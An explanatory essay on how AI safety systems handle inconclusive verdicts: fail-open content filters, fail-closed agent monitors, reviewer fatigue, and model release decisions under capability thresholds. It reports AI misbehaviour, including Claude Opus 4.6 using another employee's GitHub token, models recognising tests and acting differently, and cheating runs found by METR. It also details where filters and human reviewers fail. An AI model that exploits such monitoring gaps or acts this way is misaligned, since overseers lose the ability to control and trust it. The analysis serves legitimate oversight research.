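Azure OpenAI, Microsoft's service for running OpenAI's models, checks prompts and answers for hate, sexual content, violence and self-harm. Microsoft's *Content filtering overview* explains that if the filter is down or too slow, the request still completes without filtering, which is known as failing open.

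The program that sent the request can detect that the content was not filtered, but only if its developer wrote it to check. The response has the status code 200, which normally means success, and the model's answer looks complete. Microsoft advises developers to check for an error entry with the message "The contents are not filtered". The person reading the answer sees no warning unless the program adds one.

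Microsoft's documentation has also used two names for the field that contains this error, `content_filter_result` in November 2025 and `content_filter_results` in April 2026. A program that looked for the error only under the wrong name could treat an unfiltered answer as one that had passed the filter. If the filter failed on one request in 1,000, a service with a million daily requests would return about 1,000 unfiltered answers a day.

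Google's Model Armor, which screens prompts and responses for the company's Gemini models, also fails open when it cannot complete a check. According to Google Cloud's *Integrate Model Armor with Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform*, the platform skips the screening and continues if Model Armor is unavailable in the region, is temporarily unreachable, or has an internal error. Some configuration mistakes do stop a request, such as naming a set of filter settings that does not exist in that region.

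Google's customers must turn on a logging service to see the screening results. *Testing Google Cloud Model Armor*, from the documentation for the independent testing tool Promptfoo, warns that a normal response does not prove that the screening ran. It recommends recording skipped checks separately from clean results. A skipped check is an invalid result, and counting it as clean would record it as a negative one.

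Coding agents tend to fail closed. In auto mode, Claude Code denies an action if it gets no usable verdict from Anthropic's server, for example because the check times out or the verdict arrives in a form it cannot read. When a request to the monitor fails, the user may see a message that auto mode "cannot determine the safety of" the action.

Codex can also send requests for extra permissions to a second model for review. A flowchart in Vaughan's *Guardian Review IDs, Timeouts and Delta Transcripts* (2026) shows that Codex denies the action if that model times out.

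| System | What happens without a verdict | How the caller or user can tell |
|---|---|---|
| Azure OpenAI content filter | The answer goes out unfiltered | An error entry inside a successful response |
| Google's Model Armor with Gemini | The request continues unscreened | Not from an ordinary response; customers need the logs |
| Claude Code auto mode | The action does not run | A message about the failed check |
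| Codex auto-review | The action does not run | A timeout notice, separate from a denial |

The difference probably reflects what each company expects to lose. If a content filter failed closed, an outage would stop every application that depended on it, and most of the blocked text would be harmless. A coding agent can delete files or leak passwords, and a user who is present can approve a blocked command by hand. But if an application on Azure uses the model's text to trigger payments or messages, its developer should treat an unfiltered answer as undecided and hold it.

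A system can also release text before the check is finished. Microsoft's *Content filtering*, from 2024, describes two ways to show an answer as the model writes it. By default, the service held each piece of text until the filter had checked it. Approved customers could instead show the text at once, and a warning came within about 1,000 characters of an offending passage. The program could remove the passage from the screen, but the user might already have read it.

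Failing closed is less disruptive if the agent can find another way to do its work. In OpenAI's internal use, Codex found an acceptable solution after a denial in more than half of cases. During an outage, however, the monitor cannot approve the alternative either, so the sensible response is to wait and retry. The system should therefore report to the agent whether the monitor rejected the action or never assessed it.

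*When Guardian Approval Goes Wrong* (Vaughan, 2026) reports that Codex displayed timeouts and denials identically until a fix in April 2026, so a user could think a command had been rejected as dangerous when the network was just slow. Codex now reports the two separately. According to OpenAI's *Auto-review*, it also tells the agent that a timeout alone does not prove the action unsafe.

Both companies limit how many denials an agent can receive. Claude Code hands control to the user after 3 denials in a row or 20 in a session, and ends the run if no user is present. Codex interrupts the agent after 3 denials in a row or 10 within the last 50 reviews.

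### Rules that watching cannot settle

Sometimes the monitor works perfectly and the answer is still unknown because it depends on what the agent does next. Computer scientists study this problem in runtime verification, which checks a running program against a precisely stated rule. Bauer, Leucker and Schallhart (2011), in *Runtime Verification for LTL and TLTL*, use three verdicts:

- Satisfied: the rule will hold however the run continues.
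- Violated: the rule is broken however the run continues.
- Inconclusive: some continuations would satisfy the rule and others would break it.

Under the rule "the agent must not delete anything before it has made a backup", the verdict is inconclusive if the agent has only read some files. If it then makes a backup, the rule is permanently satisfied. If it deletes something first, the rule is permanently violated.

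For other rules, the monitor can reach only one of the two definite verdicts. "The agent never sends data outside the company" can be violated at any moment, but the monitor can't declare it satisfied while the agent is still able to send data. With "the agent will at some point delete its temporary files", the monitor can declare the rule satisfied once all the files are deleted, but it can't declare a violation as long as the agent keeps running, because the agent may still delete them.

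For some rules, a monitor can never conclude that the rule has been satisfied or that it has been broken. One example is "whenever the agent opens a connection to another computer, it later closes it". If a connection is open, the agent may still close it. If every connection is closed, the agent may open another and leave it open forever. Every finite run can therefore continue in ways that satisfy the rule and in ways that break it, so the verdict stays inconclusive however long the monitor watches.

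Adding a deadline to the rule solves this problem, though waiting does not. If the agent must close each connection within 60 seconds, the monitor can report a violation as soon as one stays open longer. The definitions also assume that a run may go on forever, but most agent sessions end. The monitor can then check whether any connection is still open, but by then it is too late to stop the agent from misusing one.

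An inconclusive verdict of this kind is no reason to suspect the agent. Every run starts inconclusive under the backup rule, so a system that blocked inconclusive runs would never let an agent begin. The system should let the agent continue and step in only before an action that would break the rule, in this case a deletion without a backup.

### Monitors with a third label

Qwen3Guard, one of the filters in the CorrectGuard study, labels text "safe", "unsafe" or "controversial". Its developers at Alibaba use "controversial" for content whose harmfulness depends on the context or on which platform's standards apply. The operator chooses whether to treat such content as unsafe (the strict setting) or safe (the loose setting).

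The label "controversial" therefore mainly marks content on which platforms' policies differ. A text about gambling may be clear and still get this label, because a betting forum would allow it and a children's website would not. A second reading won't help, because the operator has to decide what the platform allows. The setting applies that decision in advance to all content with this label. The label does not show whether the filter was uncertain which of the three labels fits.

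*SAFETY SENTRY* (Chen, Hu and Wang, 2026) describes a monitor that chooses between "execute", "ask" and "refuse" before each action by an agent. It chooses "ask" when an action could be acceptable but its purpose or target is unclear. The question then goes to the user, who can often supply the missing information.

The monitor gives each answer a probability, and a fixed rule turns the three probabilities into a decision:

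1. If "refuse" is at least as probable as each of the other two, refuse.
2. Otherwise, divide the probability of "execute" by the combined probability of "execute" and "ask". If the result reaches a threshold that the operator has set, execute.
3. If it does not, ask the user.

Suppose the probabilities are 60% for "execute", 30% for "ask" and 10% for "refuse". The calculation in the second step gives 60/90, or 67%. The action runs if the threshold is 50%, but the monitor asks first if it is 80%. An operator can make the monitor more cautious by raising the threshold, without retraining it.

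The rule has a weakness when "refuse" is a close second. If the probabilities are 48%, 7% and 45%, the second step gives 48/55, or 87%, so the action runs even with a threshold of 80%, although the monitor put the probability of "refuse" at 45%. An operator who fears irreversible harm could have the system ask the user whenever the probability of "refuse" exceeds a low limit.

Chen and colleagues trained the monitor on 7,767 examples and tested it on 1,436 others. Many of the examples came from agents working in real software, such as team chat, health records and password management tools. Two language models labelled each example, and the researchers settled disagreements and checked the whole test set. Some examples included a short profile of the user, and the right answer for the same action could depend on that profile. A cautious user wanted to confirm irreversible operations, while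 a permissive one had approved routine work in advance.

Safety Sentry was more accurate than every model in the comparison. The best large commercial models, including Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, chose the right answer in about 70 to 73% of cases. Small open models executed more than 56% of the actions they should have asked about. DeepSeek-V3 asked about only 3.7% of the actions it should have executed, but it executed more than 57% of the actions it should have asked about. Safety Sentry kept both kinds of error low. One threshold keeps unnecessary questions to 5% or less, and a higher one keeps missed questions to 5% or less.

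Part of this lead probably comes from the training data. Safety Sentry learned from examples labelled the same way as the test set, whereas the other models received only written instructions. Its performance still held up on an email service that the researchers left out of training. But the test counts "ask" as correct whenever the label is "ask", regardless of how carefully a user would answer.

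### Whether the reviewer pays attention

Many systems send undecided cases to a person, but people may be too busy to read them. *RADAR at Meta* (Vaughan, 2026) cites Meta's figures that code changes per developer rose by 51% while review capacity stayed flat. If reviewers read every change, they would have about a third less time for each one. In fact, a smaller share of changes received a timely review.

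Meta responded with RADAR, an automatic review system that approved and merged more than 331,000 of the roughly 535,000 changes it reviewed. The merged changes caused production incidents at one-fiftieth the rate of changes that people had reviewed. But RADAR selects changes by risk and presumably left the more dangerous ones to people, so the comparison doesn't show that it reviews code better than they do.

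In *Oversight Has a Capacity*, Turan (2026) used a simulation to test whether sending more actions to a reviewer can make a system less safe. The study used 125 actions by coding agents, most of them deliberately hard to judge. Turan labelled 42 as safe, 52 as needing approval and 31 as actions to block.

A language model then played three reviewers, one cautious, one pragmatic and one strict about compliance. Their agreement was 0.52 on a scale where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. The pragmatic reviewer called 87 actions safe and the cautious one 45. Because Turan gave the reviewers different attitudes, some disagreement was inevitable, and the score does not measure how often real people would disagree.

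In a separate simulation of fatigue, Turan assumed that a reviewer catches every dangerous action at first. He also assumed that after a certain number of reviews, the share caught falls by 2 percentage points with each further review, to a minimum of 20%. A reviewer who starts to tire after 25 reviews would reach that minimum after 65. Actions that the monitor did not send to the reviewer ran automatically.

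| Reviews before fatigue begins | Safest share to send to the reviewer | Dangerous actions let through at that share | Dangerous actions let through if the reviewer sees everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 64% | 56% | 69% |
| 25 | 64% | 42% | 57% |
| 50 | 72% | 22% | 39% |

In all three cases, sending every action to the reviewer let through more harm than sending 64 to 72% of them. Turan assumed the decline from fatigue rather than measuring it in people, and acknowledges that the result follows from that assumption. The percentages also depend on the set of actions, two thirds of which were dangerous. In ordinary use nearly all actions are harmless, so the safest share to send would probably be much smaller. The comparison would also change if the system blocked whatever the reviewer had no time to read.

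In Anthropic's study, paid testers refused only 13.6% of the planted dangerous commands. They blocked about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more earlier requests, while the automatic monitor's rate stayed flat. Fatigue is a likely reason for the drop, but hasty testers may also have got through more requests and so made up more of the later group. The testers were working in a test environment, and Anthropic was promoting the automatic alternative.

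The early figure is more worrying than the decline. Turan's simulated reviewer starts out perfect, whereas these testers missed about five in six dangerous commands before they had much reason to be tired, so limiting the number of requests would not be enough to make such reviewers reliable.

Data from ordinary use suggest similar habits. Claude Code's users approved 97% of requests for permission. Most commands are harmless and a careful user would approve them too, so this rate alone doesn't prove carelessness. But many people switched the questions off when there were too many. At some point, 62% of users had bypassed the permission checks or told Claude Code to stop asking about shell commands, and a quarter of interactive sessions started with the checks bypassed.

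Users were more critical of whole plans, rejecting 39% of those Claude presented. They may have rejected many of these for being poor rather than dangerous, but the contrast suggests that people review a few important questions more carefully than many small ones.

Reviewing undecided sessions can cost more than leaving them unread if the reviewers are inattentive. In the example of 10,000 sessions, reviewing the 492 undecided ones cost 4,140 when reviewers caught 90% of the harmful sessions. If they caught only 17%, with the same rate of false alarms, the cost would be 12,900: 2,460 for the reviews, 9,960 for missed harm and 480 for wrongful blocks. Clearing all 492 unread would cost 12,000, and blocking them all would cost 9,600. Reviewers might do better than Anthropic's testers if they knew that the monitor's result was inconclusive, but an operator should measure this instead of assuming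 it.

Planting dangerous cases among the real ones would show how many the reviewers catch as their workload grows, and how vulnerable the system is to someone deliberately overloading them.

The operator can also reduce the number of cases people have to read. If an automatic second test checks the 492 sessions first, a reviewer can read only the 35 or so that it flags. About one in 3 of those is harmful, compared with one in 41 of the full set, so the reviewer has more reason to stay alert. However, the reviewer won't see the one harmful session that the second test clears.

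On some days there will still be more cases than reviewers can read carefully, so the operator needs a default for the rest. Irreversible actions can stay blocked until someone reviews them, while the agent keeps working with reduced permissions.

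## Release decisions when an evaluation settles nothing

A developer about to release a model can face the same problem as an operator whose monitor has given no verdict. The developer has set a danger threshold, such as the ability to help people with basic scientific training make a known biological weapon, but its tests do not show whether the model has crossed it. More is at stake in a release than in a single command. A company can withdraw a model that runs on its own servers, but it cannot recall a model after publishing its files.

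### Three rules for a doubtful threshold

| Rule | What the developer does | Who has to prove their case |
|---|---|---|
| Treat doubt as a crossing | Adds the safeguards meant for a dangerous model, or delays the release | The developer must show that the model is below the threshold |
| Treat doubt as no crossing | Releases the model with its existing safeguards | Anyone who wants restrictions must show that the model is above it |
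| Decide on other evidence and say so | Weighs whatever else it knows and publishes its reasoning | The developer must make an argument that outsiders can check |

Supporters of treating doubt as a crossing argue that a missed danger usually does far more harm than an unnecessary safeguard. Suppose a model has a 10% chance of having crossed the threshold, unnecessary safeguards cause a loss of 1, and releasing a dangerous model without safeguards causes a loss of 50. The expected loss is then 5 without safeguards and 0.9 with them. Under the formula for a single threshold, B/(M + B), where B is the loss from unnecessary safeguards and M is the loss from a missed danger, the developer should add safeguards at any probability above about 2%. Supporters also argue that the developer should carry the burden of proof because it chose to build the model and knows most about it.

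This calculation assumes that the safeguards work and cause only a small loss. If the only adequate response were to cancel the release, at a loss of 20, cancelling would make sense only above a probability of 29%. At 10%, the developer should proceed with the release.

One argument for treating a model as below a capability threshold when the evidence is unclear is that no finite set of tests can prove that a model lacks an ability, so a developer who had to prove this could never release anything. Restrictions also do harm, for example when a filter blocks a biologist's legitimate question, and a company that raises the alarm over many harmless models may be ignored when one is dangerous. This rule depends on serious danger being unlikely to begin with and on someone noticing it in time to respond. The second assumption is weak for biological weapons, since the first sign of danger could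 be an attack.

A developer can avoid both defaults by deciding on other evidence. Developers usually know more about a model than formal tests show, because staff have used it and can compare it with earlier ones. METR reasoned this way about GPT-5.6 Sol, falling back on other benchmarks and the long-term trend. But the developer chooses which evidence to count, so the rule works only if outsiders can check the argument.

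### Precaution with Claude Opus 4

In May 2025, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 under a stricter set of protections called AI Safety Level 3. These include security measures against theft of the model and filters that block help with chemical and biological weapons. Anthropic had not established that Opus 4 could give people with basic technical training significant help with such weapons, but it added the protections because it could no longer rule this out.

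Holden Karnofsky works at Anthropic and led the rewrite of the policy that contains its thresholds. In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Karnofsky (2026) reported that more than nine months later, after a well-resourced randomised trial, the company still had no compelling evidence that the risk was high. He believes the policy made Anthropic's filters much harder to defeat, but he is unsure whether this was worth all the effort.

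In April 2026, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview still said it was hard to be confident whether the model had crossed the threshold for known weapons, and Anthropic again applied strong filters. By September, Anthropic had a definite answer for a newer model. Its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 states that the model could meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background make a known weapon. This doesn't show that Opus 4 could have done so, because the newer model was much more capable.

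Once the safeguards are in place, finding out whether a model has crossed the threshold matters less, and Anthropic says it may then analyse the question in less detail.

Other developers have taken similar precautions. In July 2025 OpenAI applied its safeguards for "High" biological capability to ChatGPT agent, although it had no definitive evidence that the model met OpenAI's definition of that level. Google DeepMind sets an alert level below each of its thresholds, to gain time before a model crosses one. In 2025 it reported that Gemini 2.5 Pro had reached the alert level for help with cyberattacks but not the threshold, and it sped up its work on safeguards.

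### Claude Opus 4.6 and the missing assessment

Apollo Research received an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 on 24 January 2026 and another version two days later. Its preliminary tests found no extreme misalignment, but the model very often mentioned that it might be in a test. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 4.6, published in February, includes a statement that Apollo helped write. Apollo gave no formal assessment because it did not believe it could learn much about the model's alignment without substantial further experiments, which it expected to take significant time. According to the statement, Apollo's testing "should not provide evidence for or against the alignment of Claude Opus 4.6".

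Apollo's statement prevents readers from taking the result as reassurance. Many would have done so if Apollo had reported only that it had found no extreme misalignment, even though that was true. The doubt arose because the model recognised tests, and with more time Apollo might have built tests that it did not recognise.

The AI Security Institute also tested an early version of Opus 4.6 over three working days and found no case in which the model sabotaged safety research. The table compares the model's results in these tests with those of two earlier models.

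| | Sonnet 4.5 | Opus 4.5 | Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mentions being tested | 11.4% | 11.0% | 2.3% |
| Picks the test out of a pair of conversations | 62% | 72% | 80% |
| Recognises a single conversation as a test | 15% | 12.5% | 45.5% |
| Refuses safety research tasks | 62% | 60% | 26% |

Opus 4.6 mentioned tests less often than the earlier models but was better at recognising them. Its low rate of mentions is therefore little reassurance, and the institute warned that the model might behave differently when it had a real opportunity for sabotage. However, the model also refused less often, so the institute could observe its work in more of the runs, which made the result more informative.

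### What Anthropic relied on instead

Anthropic ran about 2,400 automated investigations of Opus 4.6. A version of Opus 4.5 without the usual safety training conducted them and scored the results. Anthropic also tried suppressing the internal signals that appear when the model recognises a test, to see whether its behaviour changed.

Anthropic also gathered evidence from ordinary work. Its staff used versions of the model for engineering and submitted hundreds of observations, while a monitor checked about 10% of the model's actions in their coding sessions. The model sometimes behaved recklessly. In one case it needed access to GitHub, a site for sharing code, and used an access token it had identified as another employee's. Anthropic saw no sign of systematic deception.

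Evidence from ordinary use is valuable because the model has less reason to suspect a test, but it can reveal only behaviour that occurs fairly often and that staff or the monitor can recognise. Anthropic acknowledged that the model's awareness of tests moderately affected some of its behaviour, but concluded that this was not hiding important problems and that the model was very unlikely to pose a significant risk of catastrophe through sabotage.

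Anthropic's tests also did not settle whether Opus 4.6 could fully automate the work of an entry-level remote researcher at the company. Under the policy then in force, a model with this ability crossed a threshold. Opus 4.6's benchmark scores were roughly at the level where Anthropic could no longer easily rule out this ability, so the company relied mainly on staff impressions and a survey of 16 employees. None of the 16 believed the model could do the job, even with the improvements they expected soon.

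Anthropic decided that the model had not crossed the threshold, but still published a sabotage risk report, which its policy required only for models that had. Anthropic (2026) explained in its log of policy changes that showing a model was below the threshold had come to require assessments "more subjective than we would like". The policy's other requirement for such models was a level of security that the company already had in place, so Anthropic took much the same steps as it would have if the model had crossed the threshold.

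Anthropic did not take similar steps at a higher threshold for help with weapons. In a trial with experts, participants using Opus 4.6 still made errors that would have caused their laboratory procedures to fail, and Anthropic judged that the model was below the threshold. It admitted to substantial uncertainty, partly because it knew little about the people who might attempt such an attack. It kept its existing protections, which comes close to assuming that a model is below a threshold whenever there is doubt.

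### METR's review

METR examined an unredacted copy of the sabotage report. In its *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the model's misaligned actions was "very low but not negligible", but it was less satisfied with the evidence.

METR's main criticism was that the alignment assessment might not be sensitive enough. Anthropic had relied heavily on artificial scenarios without studying in depth how often the model recognised them and how this affected its behaviour. METR also knew of misbehaviour that the assessment had not caught. In its own tests, it had found 19 runs in which Opus 4.6 cheated and 5 in which Opus 4.5 did, although it had not checked the two models in the same way. If the assessment had missed mild problems, it could have missed others. METR rated 15 claims and marked only one as "uncertain", the claim that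 Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to be capable of hiding misaligned goals from such an assessment.

The staff survey was METR's other major concern. Of the 16 employees, three had at first thought it likely that the model could replace an entry-level researcher after three months of improvements to its tools, and two had thought it already could. All five changed their answers after Anthropic followed up. METR noted that the follow-up might have pressured them, and it recommended replacing the survey with more rigorous tests, which it thought were still possible to build.

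METR added that it was more confident in its conclusion because the public had already been using the model for weeks without a major incident. Anthropic did not have this evidence when it decided to release the model. METR's agreement in March therefore doesn't show that the evidence available in early February was sufficient.

Anthropic could have vetoed the review's publication. METR reported that the only change was to the wording of one minor point, to reveal less about the model's training.

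### From ruling out a threshold to arguing about risk

Anthropic had already changed its policy by the time METR finished its review. Under the earlier version, 2.2, Anthropic tested whether a model's abilities were "sufficiently far below" each threshold for its basic protections to remain appropriate. The burden of proof was on the company, as the decision on Opus 4 shows.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) took effect on 24 February. It made three changes that affect doubtful cases:

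- Earlier versions attached a list of required protections to each threshold. Version 3.0 instead recommends that developers make a "strong argument" that the risk is low, because Anthropic had found such lists too rigid for future models.
- For the most demanding safeguards, this is a recommendation to the whole industry. Anthropic does not promise to follow it if competitors do not.
- Anthropic must publish a Risk Report every three to six months, with an overall assessment of the danger from its models and its reasons for continuing.

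The policy still requires Anthropic to address whether a model has crossed a threshold. But in the system card for Mythos Preview, Anthropic said it would focus less on whether an evaluation could "rule in" or "rule out" a threshold and more on the overall risk. This shift began in October 2024, when the company replaced tests specified in advance with a requirement to argue that a model was far enough from each threshold, partly because fixed tests could miss new dangers.

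Version 3.0 also dropped the entry-level researcher threshold, so Anthropic never had to settle that question for later models. One replacement threshold is much higher and requires the ability to compress two years of AI progress into one. Another covers models with enough access and skill to make serious sabotage plausible. Anthropic calls this second threshold similar in spirit to the old one and believes that several of its past models meet it. For those models, the company must describe their behaviour, its monitoring and the remaining risk, but it no longer has to prove that they lack the ability.

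### Defenders and critics of the change

Karnofsky defends the new policy by describing a "grey zone" in which a company can no longer show that the risk is low but nobody can show that it is high. He expects Anthropic to stay in this zone for a long time. He thinks that if it stopped work alone during that time, competitors would continue and the public would see a false alarm. He also argues that the old policy put pressure on the company's judgement. Some future thresholds would have required protection against theft by governments, which he sees no plausible way to achieve within about two years without something close to a pause.

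Williams and Freund, writing for the AI governance research organisation GovAI, accept much of this reasoning in *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*. They agree that a company has an incentive not to declare a crossing if doing so would force it to stop. Their main concern is that Anthropic no longer implies it will pause when it cannot keep risks acceptable, which they think makes the release of a dangerous model more likely. They also think a pause would have warned others more credibly than a report in which the company calls the risk unacceptable and then justifies the release.

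Williams and Freund also object that Anthropic still largely judges itself. Version 3.0 requires a full outside review only if a Risk Report covers extremely capable models and omits significant information. On balance, though, they prefer an honest policy to a promise the company would not keep. They note that the old promise already had an exception for when competitors were less careful.

The argument about incentives is a good reason to make the consequences of crossing a threshold less extreme, but a weaker reason to leave them to the company's discretion, because the same commercial pressure can affect how the company judges its overall risk. Outside reviewers can limit this problem if they see the full evidence and are free to disagree. Since April 2026, the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps oversee Anthropic, has had the power to request such a review, and the reviewers have needed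 its approval.

The company can also resolve doubt by changing the threshold. The threshold for novel weapons originally referred to "significant help" for capable groups. Anthropic conceded that, read very literally, this covered Mythos Preview and many other models, because they make any team more productive. In May it revised the wording in its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), under which a model meets the threshold if it can stand in for the rare experts whom a well-funded team would otherwise have to recruit. The new definition is clearer and closer to the danger. But a developer that rewrites a threshold when a model reaches it could keep moving it, so outsiders should also judge each model by the old wording.

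Version 3.4 eases the burden of proof for one kind of threshold crossing. If AI progress doubles in speed, Anthropic does not have to prove that automated research caused the change. The threshold counts as crossed if that cause is plausible and the trend seems likely to lead to even faster progress.

### Threshold decisions up to December 2026

In most of its recent decisions, Anthropic has given a definite answer and stated its doubts. In September 2026, it judged "with some uncertainty" that Mythos 5.1 had not crossed the threshold for novel weapons. It also raised its estimate of the risk of catastrophe from misaligned models from "very low" to "low". It did so because it had become less certain after incidents in which its models misbehaved during cybersecurity tests, not because it had proof of greater danger. Raising a risk estimate because of uncertainty is a milder precaution than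 treating a threshold as crossed when there is doubt.

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) follows the same approach. It divides the argument about misalignment into separate claims and gives many of them a degree of confidence, such as "very unlikely" or "somewhat unlikely". It lists as a limitation that models may recognise tests more often than Anthropic believes.

Anthropic's latest release, on 9 November, offers one model in two forms. According to *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), anyone can use Fable, which has strong safeguards for cybersecurity and biology. Organisations doing beneficial work in those fields can apply for Mythos. This resembles reduced permissions for an agent, because most users get a useful model while the company limits access to the abilities that worry it most.

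Anthropic judged that Mythos 5.2 was also below the threshold for novel weapons. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, Mowshowitz (2026) agreed but doubted that such tests would reveal a sudden jump in ability beforehand. He was much more critical of how Anthropic handled the threshold for automated research.

| Date | Anthropic model | Threshold and answer | Action |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 2025 | Opus 4 | Known weapons: could not rule it out | Added stricter protections |
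| February 2026 | Opus 4.6 | Entry-level researcher: no, but hard to rule out | Published a sabotage report anyway |
| April 2026 | Mythos Preview | Known weapons: hard to be confident | Applied strong filters |
| September 2026 | Mythos 5.1 | Known weapons: yes; novel weapons: no, with some uncertainty | Kept the existing biological safeguards in the public version |
| November 2026 | Mythos 5.2 | Novel weapons: no | Offered a public version with safeguards and restricted access to the other |

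Anthropic's most restrictive decision in this period was to withhold Mythos Preview from the public in April, mainly because of the model's skill at finding and exploiting software flaws. Anthropic states that its scaling policy did not require this, so a developer that looked only at its formal thresholds could have released the model.

On cyberattacks, OpenAI gave GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra the highest rating in its framework, "Critical", and the AI Security Institute considered its own tests to support that rating. Evaluators do not need a rule for doubtful cases when a model succeeds in every run.

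### What a financial auditor would do

Financial auditors have a standard way to report that they could not reach a conclusion. International Standard on Auditing 705 sets out three alternatives to a clean opinion on a company's accounts:

- A *qualified opinion* means that the accounts are sound except for a specific problem, or except for a limited area that the auditor could not check.
- An *adverse opinion* means that the auditor has enough evidence to conclude that the accounts are seriously wrong throughout.
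- A *disclaimer of opinion* means that the auditor could not get enough evidence, and that any undetected errors could be both large and widespread.

In auditing terms, Apollo's statement on Opus 4.6 was in effect a disclaimer of opinion. METR's review was closer to a qualified opinion, because METR accepted the overall conclusion but not all of the evidence for it.

The standard also distinguishes between reasons for missing evidence. If a company's managers prevent the auditor from checking something important, the auditor must ask them to remove the restriction. If they refuse and the possible errors are serious enough, the auditor should resign if that is practical and legal, and otherwise disclaim an opinion. An AI evaluator could likewise report whether the doubt came from the model or from the developer, who may, for example, have allowed too little time.

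A disclaimer matters in finance because lenders, investors and regulators may act on it. Apollo's statement had no such consequences, and Anthropic released the model. AI auditors also lack an agreed standard for how much evidence is enough, so two careful auditors could disagree about whether to issue a disclaimer.

Six AI companies, including Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, have agreed with the White House to hire outside auditors by 31 December 2026, Reuters reported that month in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are due by the end of January 2027. The deadlines don't settle whether an auditor may disclaim an opinion or what would happen if one did.

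The focus on internal controls could also hide an inconclusive evaluation. An auditor might confirm that a company ran every test it had promised, even though the tests did not show whether the model was dangerous. Under its policy, Anthropic commissions a review about once a year of whether it followed its procedures, not whether the outcomes were good. The outside reviews of its Risk Reports do cover the risk itself, including whether the report contains enough information to assess it. The policy does not state that a finding of insufficient information would delay a release.

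### Would precaution stop every release?

As models improve, more of them reach the top scores on existing tests, and a test that every new model passes can no longer rule out a dangerous ability. Opus 4.6 scored about 100% on one of Anthropic's cybersecurity tests, and METR could not reliably measure time horizons above 16 hours with the tasks it had in May 2026. One objection to treating every such inconclusive result as if the model had crossed a capability threshold is that developers would soon have to stop releasing models.

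This has not happened so far, because developers have usually responded to doubt by adding safeguards. Claude Opus 4, for example, was released with stricter filters. Anthropic admits that the filters on Fable 5.1 block some harmless requests, but most users can still do their work.

The objection is much stronger when the required response is something the developer cannot achieve, such as security against a determined government. Treating doubt as a crossing then amounts to a pause, which, by the earlier calculation, takes a higher probability of danger to justify than a filter does. The sensible policy is to require light safeguards on weak evidence and burdensome ones on stronger evidence. For the most burdensome safeguards, the developer will have to rely on other evidence, which makes outside review more important. A low probability of very severe harm could still justify a pause. If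 releasing a dangerous model meant a loss of 1,000 instead of 50, cancelling the release at a loss of 20 would be right at any probability above 2%.

Harder tests, prepared in advance, can also remove some of the doubt.

### Does precaution reward developers for not testing?

If a developer must add the same safeguards whether a model has crossed a threshold or only might have, it might add them and skip the tests. Suppose the safeguards cost 10 and a thorough test costs 1. If the test has a 30% chance of showing that the model is below the threshold, it saves 3 on average, which is more than it costs. If the chance is only 5%, it saves 0.5 on average, which is less than it costs. This chance falls as models approach the threshold, so the incentive to test disappears. The public then loses information about how dangerous the model is, whether the safeguards are strong enough and how close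 the model is to the next threshold.

Assuming that a model has not crossed a threshold when the evidence is unclear creates a worse incentive. A developer that doesn't test its models won't find a danger, so it avoids paying for both the tests and the safeguards.

Under any of the three rules, the remedy is to require a minimum set of tests and to treat doubt that remains after them differently from doubt that remains because the developer did not test enough. A developer that ran the required tests and gave evaluators enough time could release the model with extra safeguards, while any other developer would have to wait. Version 3.0 of Anthropic's policy is a partial step toward this. In it, Anthropic promises "significant effort" to investigate the case that its models are dangerous, but does not specify how much testing that means or how long outside evaluators should have.

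## How to report inconclusive results

Readers can calculate a test's lowest and highest possible accuracy only if its evaluators publish how many results were inconclusive. Medical researchers have had a reporting standard for this since 2003, but most of the studies reviewers have checked did not meet it.

### The medical standard

STARD (Standards for Reporting Diagnostic Accuracy) is a checklist for researchers who compare a medical test with a reference standard. The current version, from 2015, has 30 items. Under item 15, researchers state how they handled "indeterminate" results, which in STARD means any result that is neither positive nor negative. The item also applies to the reference standard, since biopsies can fail as well as scans.

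The EQUATOR Network's *Indeterminate results*, a guide from a group that promotes better reporting of health research, encourages authors always to report how many results were indeterminate and why. Researchers have reported rates of indeterminate results of up to 40%. The guide accepts several ways of counting them. In its example, a study of scans for appendicitis in children, the researchers counted every unclear scan as an error. Readers who prefer another method can recalculate the figures only if the study gives the numbers.

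Item 19 is a flow diagram that shows how many people took part at each stage, whom the researchers excluded and why, and the test results. Shinkins and colleagues recommend that the diagram include every inconclusive result and the number of people eligible for the test, so that readers can account for patients whose scans failed.

Shinkins and colleagues also examined how often researchers follow the standard. They combined 22 reviews, published between 2005 and 2011, that had checked 1,156 studies against the original STARD checklist. Only 400 of the studies (35%) adequately reported their inconclusive results. The share ranged from 0 to 66% across the reviews, perhaps partly because some reviewers were stricter than others.

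In mid-2017, *European Radiology* began encouraging its authors to follow STARD. *Has the STARD statement improved the quality of reporting* (Stahl, Tietz et al., 2022) compared 42 studies the journal published in 2015 with 72 from 2019.

| What the study reported | 2015 | 2019 |
|---|---|---|
| How the researchers handled inconclusive results | 7 of 42 (17%) | 4 of 72 (6%) |
| A flow diagram | 9 of 42 (21%) | 36 of 72 (50%) |
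| A table of test results against the reference standard | 4 of 42 (10%) | 14 of 72 (19%) |
| Average number of STARD items, out of 29 | 15.1 | 16.3 |

The drop from 17% to 6% could be due to chance, since only 11 studies in total reported how they handled inconclusive results. Some of the other studies may have had no inconclusive results and not said so. Still, there is no sign that the journal's encouragement improved reporting of inconclusive results, and a guideline alone seems to change little. Flow diagrams did become much more common, perhaps because an editor can see at once whether a paper has one. A missing sentence about unclear scans is easier to overlook. If journals required a results table with a row for inconclusive results, editors would also notice when that row was empty.

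### Standards for AI evaluations

AI developers usually publish their test results in a model report, also called a system card. McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025), in *STREAM (ChemBio)*, propose 28 criteria for reporting tests of whether a model could help someone make chemical or biological weapons. Several of them concern inconclusive results. Evaluators should report:

- how many questions the test has, how many of them they used, and how they chose these;
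- how they handled questions with ambiguous answers;
- how far refusals affected the results, for example by giving the number of questions the model refused;
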